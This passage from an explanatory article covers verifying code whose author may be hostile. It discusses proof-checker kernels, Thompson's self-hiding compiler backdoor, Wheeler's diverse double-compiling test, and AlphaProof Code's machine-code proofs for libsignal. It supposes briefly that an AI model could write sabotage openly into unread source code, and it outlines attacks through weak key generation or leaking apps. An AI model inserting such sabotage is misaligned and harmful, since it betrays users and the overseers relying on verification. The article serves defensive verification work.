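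Paulson is also sceptical of second checkers, and on July 30 knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported the bugs that nanoda had caught, which weakens this objection, although a researcher had found them by deliberately searching for them. The two also disagree about whether to store complete proofs. Paulson considers this a waste of memory, and his preferred systems don't need to do it because only the kernel can create a theorem. When the proof's author is hostile, the extra memory seems worth using. A stored proof can be sent to another computer as plain data, so the kernel that decides whether to accept it never shares a process with the author's code. A system can also combine stored proofs with a very small kernel.

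### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

If the proof is about source code, the user also has to trust the compiler, and reading the compiler's source isn't enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in a lecture published in 1984. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it recognises two programs. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then remove the alterations from the source, and compiling that clean source with the altered compiler will still produce an altered compiler.

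Such a compiler could also recognise the compressor and add a trigger that destroys files, and the proof about the source code would still be valid. CompCert's correctness proof doesn't completely solve this problem, because people build CompCert itself with an ordinary compiler.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler that supposedly came from s, and B an unrelated compiler for the same language. The test has three steps:

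1. Compile s with B. Call the result A₁.
2. Compile s with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, byte by byte.

A₁ will usually look different from A, because B translates programs differently. But if B translates s correctly and doesn't contain a matching trick, A₁ behaves as s prescribes, so it translates s exactly as an unaltered A would. B can be slow and have bugs that don't affect its translation of s. If A came from s by compiling itself, and compiling the same source always gives the same result, A₂ and A are identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, A₂ won't, so the two will differ. In 2009 Wheeler applied the test to GCC, using an Intel compiler as B.

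A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If an AI model wrote that code and nobody has read it, the sabotage might be written openly in the source code.

A proof about machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base. The I in beh(I) ⊆ beh(S) is then the program that the processor runs, including anything the compiler added. If the compiler inserted a trigger that violates the specification S, the theorem is false and no valid proof of it exists. The theorem can still hold if the compiler added code that doesn't violate S.

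But the proof checker is also a compiled program, so an altered compiler could produce a kernel that accepts false proofs. Lean's developers reduce this risk with another kernel, con-ron. Breitner made it by having AI translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both, which is plausible for accidental bugs. For anyone who cares most about soundness, Paulson suggests Candle, a verified version of the HOL Light proof assistant. Candle's proof extends to the checker's machine code.

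### Signal's code, down to the instructions

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code combines many of these defences. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to prove security properties of the 64-bit Arm machine code of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messenger. The work took four weeks, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

In this system, an AI agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents then looks for proofs without human help. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it for the approved specification, so quietly weakening a theorem doesn't help these agents. Users still have to trust whoever approves the specification.

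The proofs cover the handshake with which two people agree on their first keys, and the "ratchet" that keeps replacing those keys as they exchange messages. They establish four properties:

- Outsiders can't learn the keys from the handshake.
- An attacker can't impersonate one person to the other.
- Someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- After such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two sides have exchanged new keys.

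These guarantees are much stronger than the no-crash theorems for open-source libraries. Earlier projects had proved similar properties of protocols on paper or in models, but these guarantees are the first to apply to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of over three million lines for the proofs. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted part in 130 hours, while the 6.5 million lines of proof would take about 16 working years. A subtle mistake could still easily go unnoticed in 26,000 lines, and the processor model has to match the real chip.

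The researchers also tried AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with known security flaws that Signal's developers fixed long ago. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This test resembles mutation testing, but with mistakes that programmers really made. It is useful evidence about the specification as well as the tool, though a hostile author would try to find a flaw unlike any of these.

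AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in the parts of the current version it examined, but those parts don't include everything that Signal's users run. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs are about a small program built around libsignal's code for one-to-one messages, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels and key generation among the exclusions.

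Key generation would be an especially attractive target for a hostile author. If the program that supplies the keys picks them from a short list its author knows, the author can try each key and read the messages, even though the proved code works exactly as specified. The apps are an even simpler target, because they have to show each message to its reader and could send a copy elsewhere after the proved code has decrypted it.
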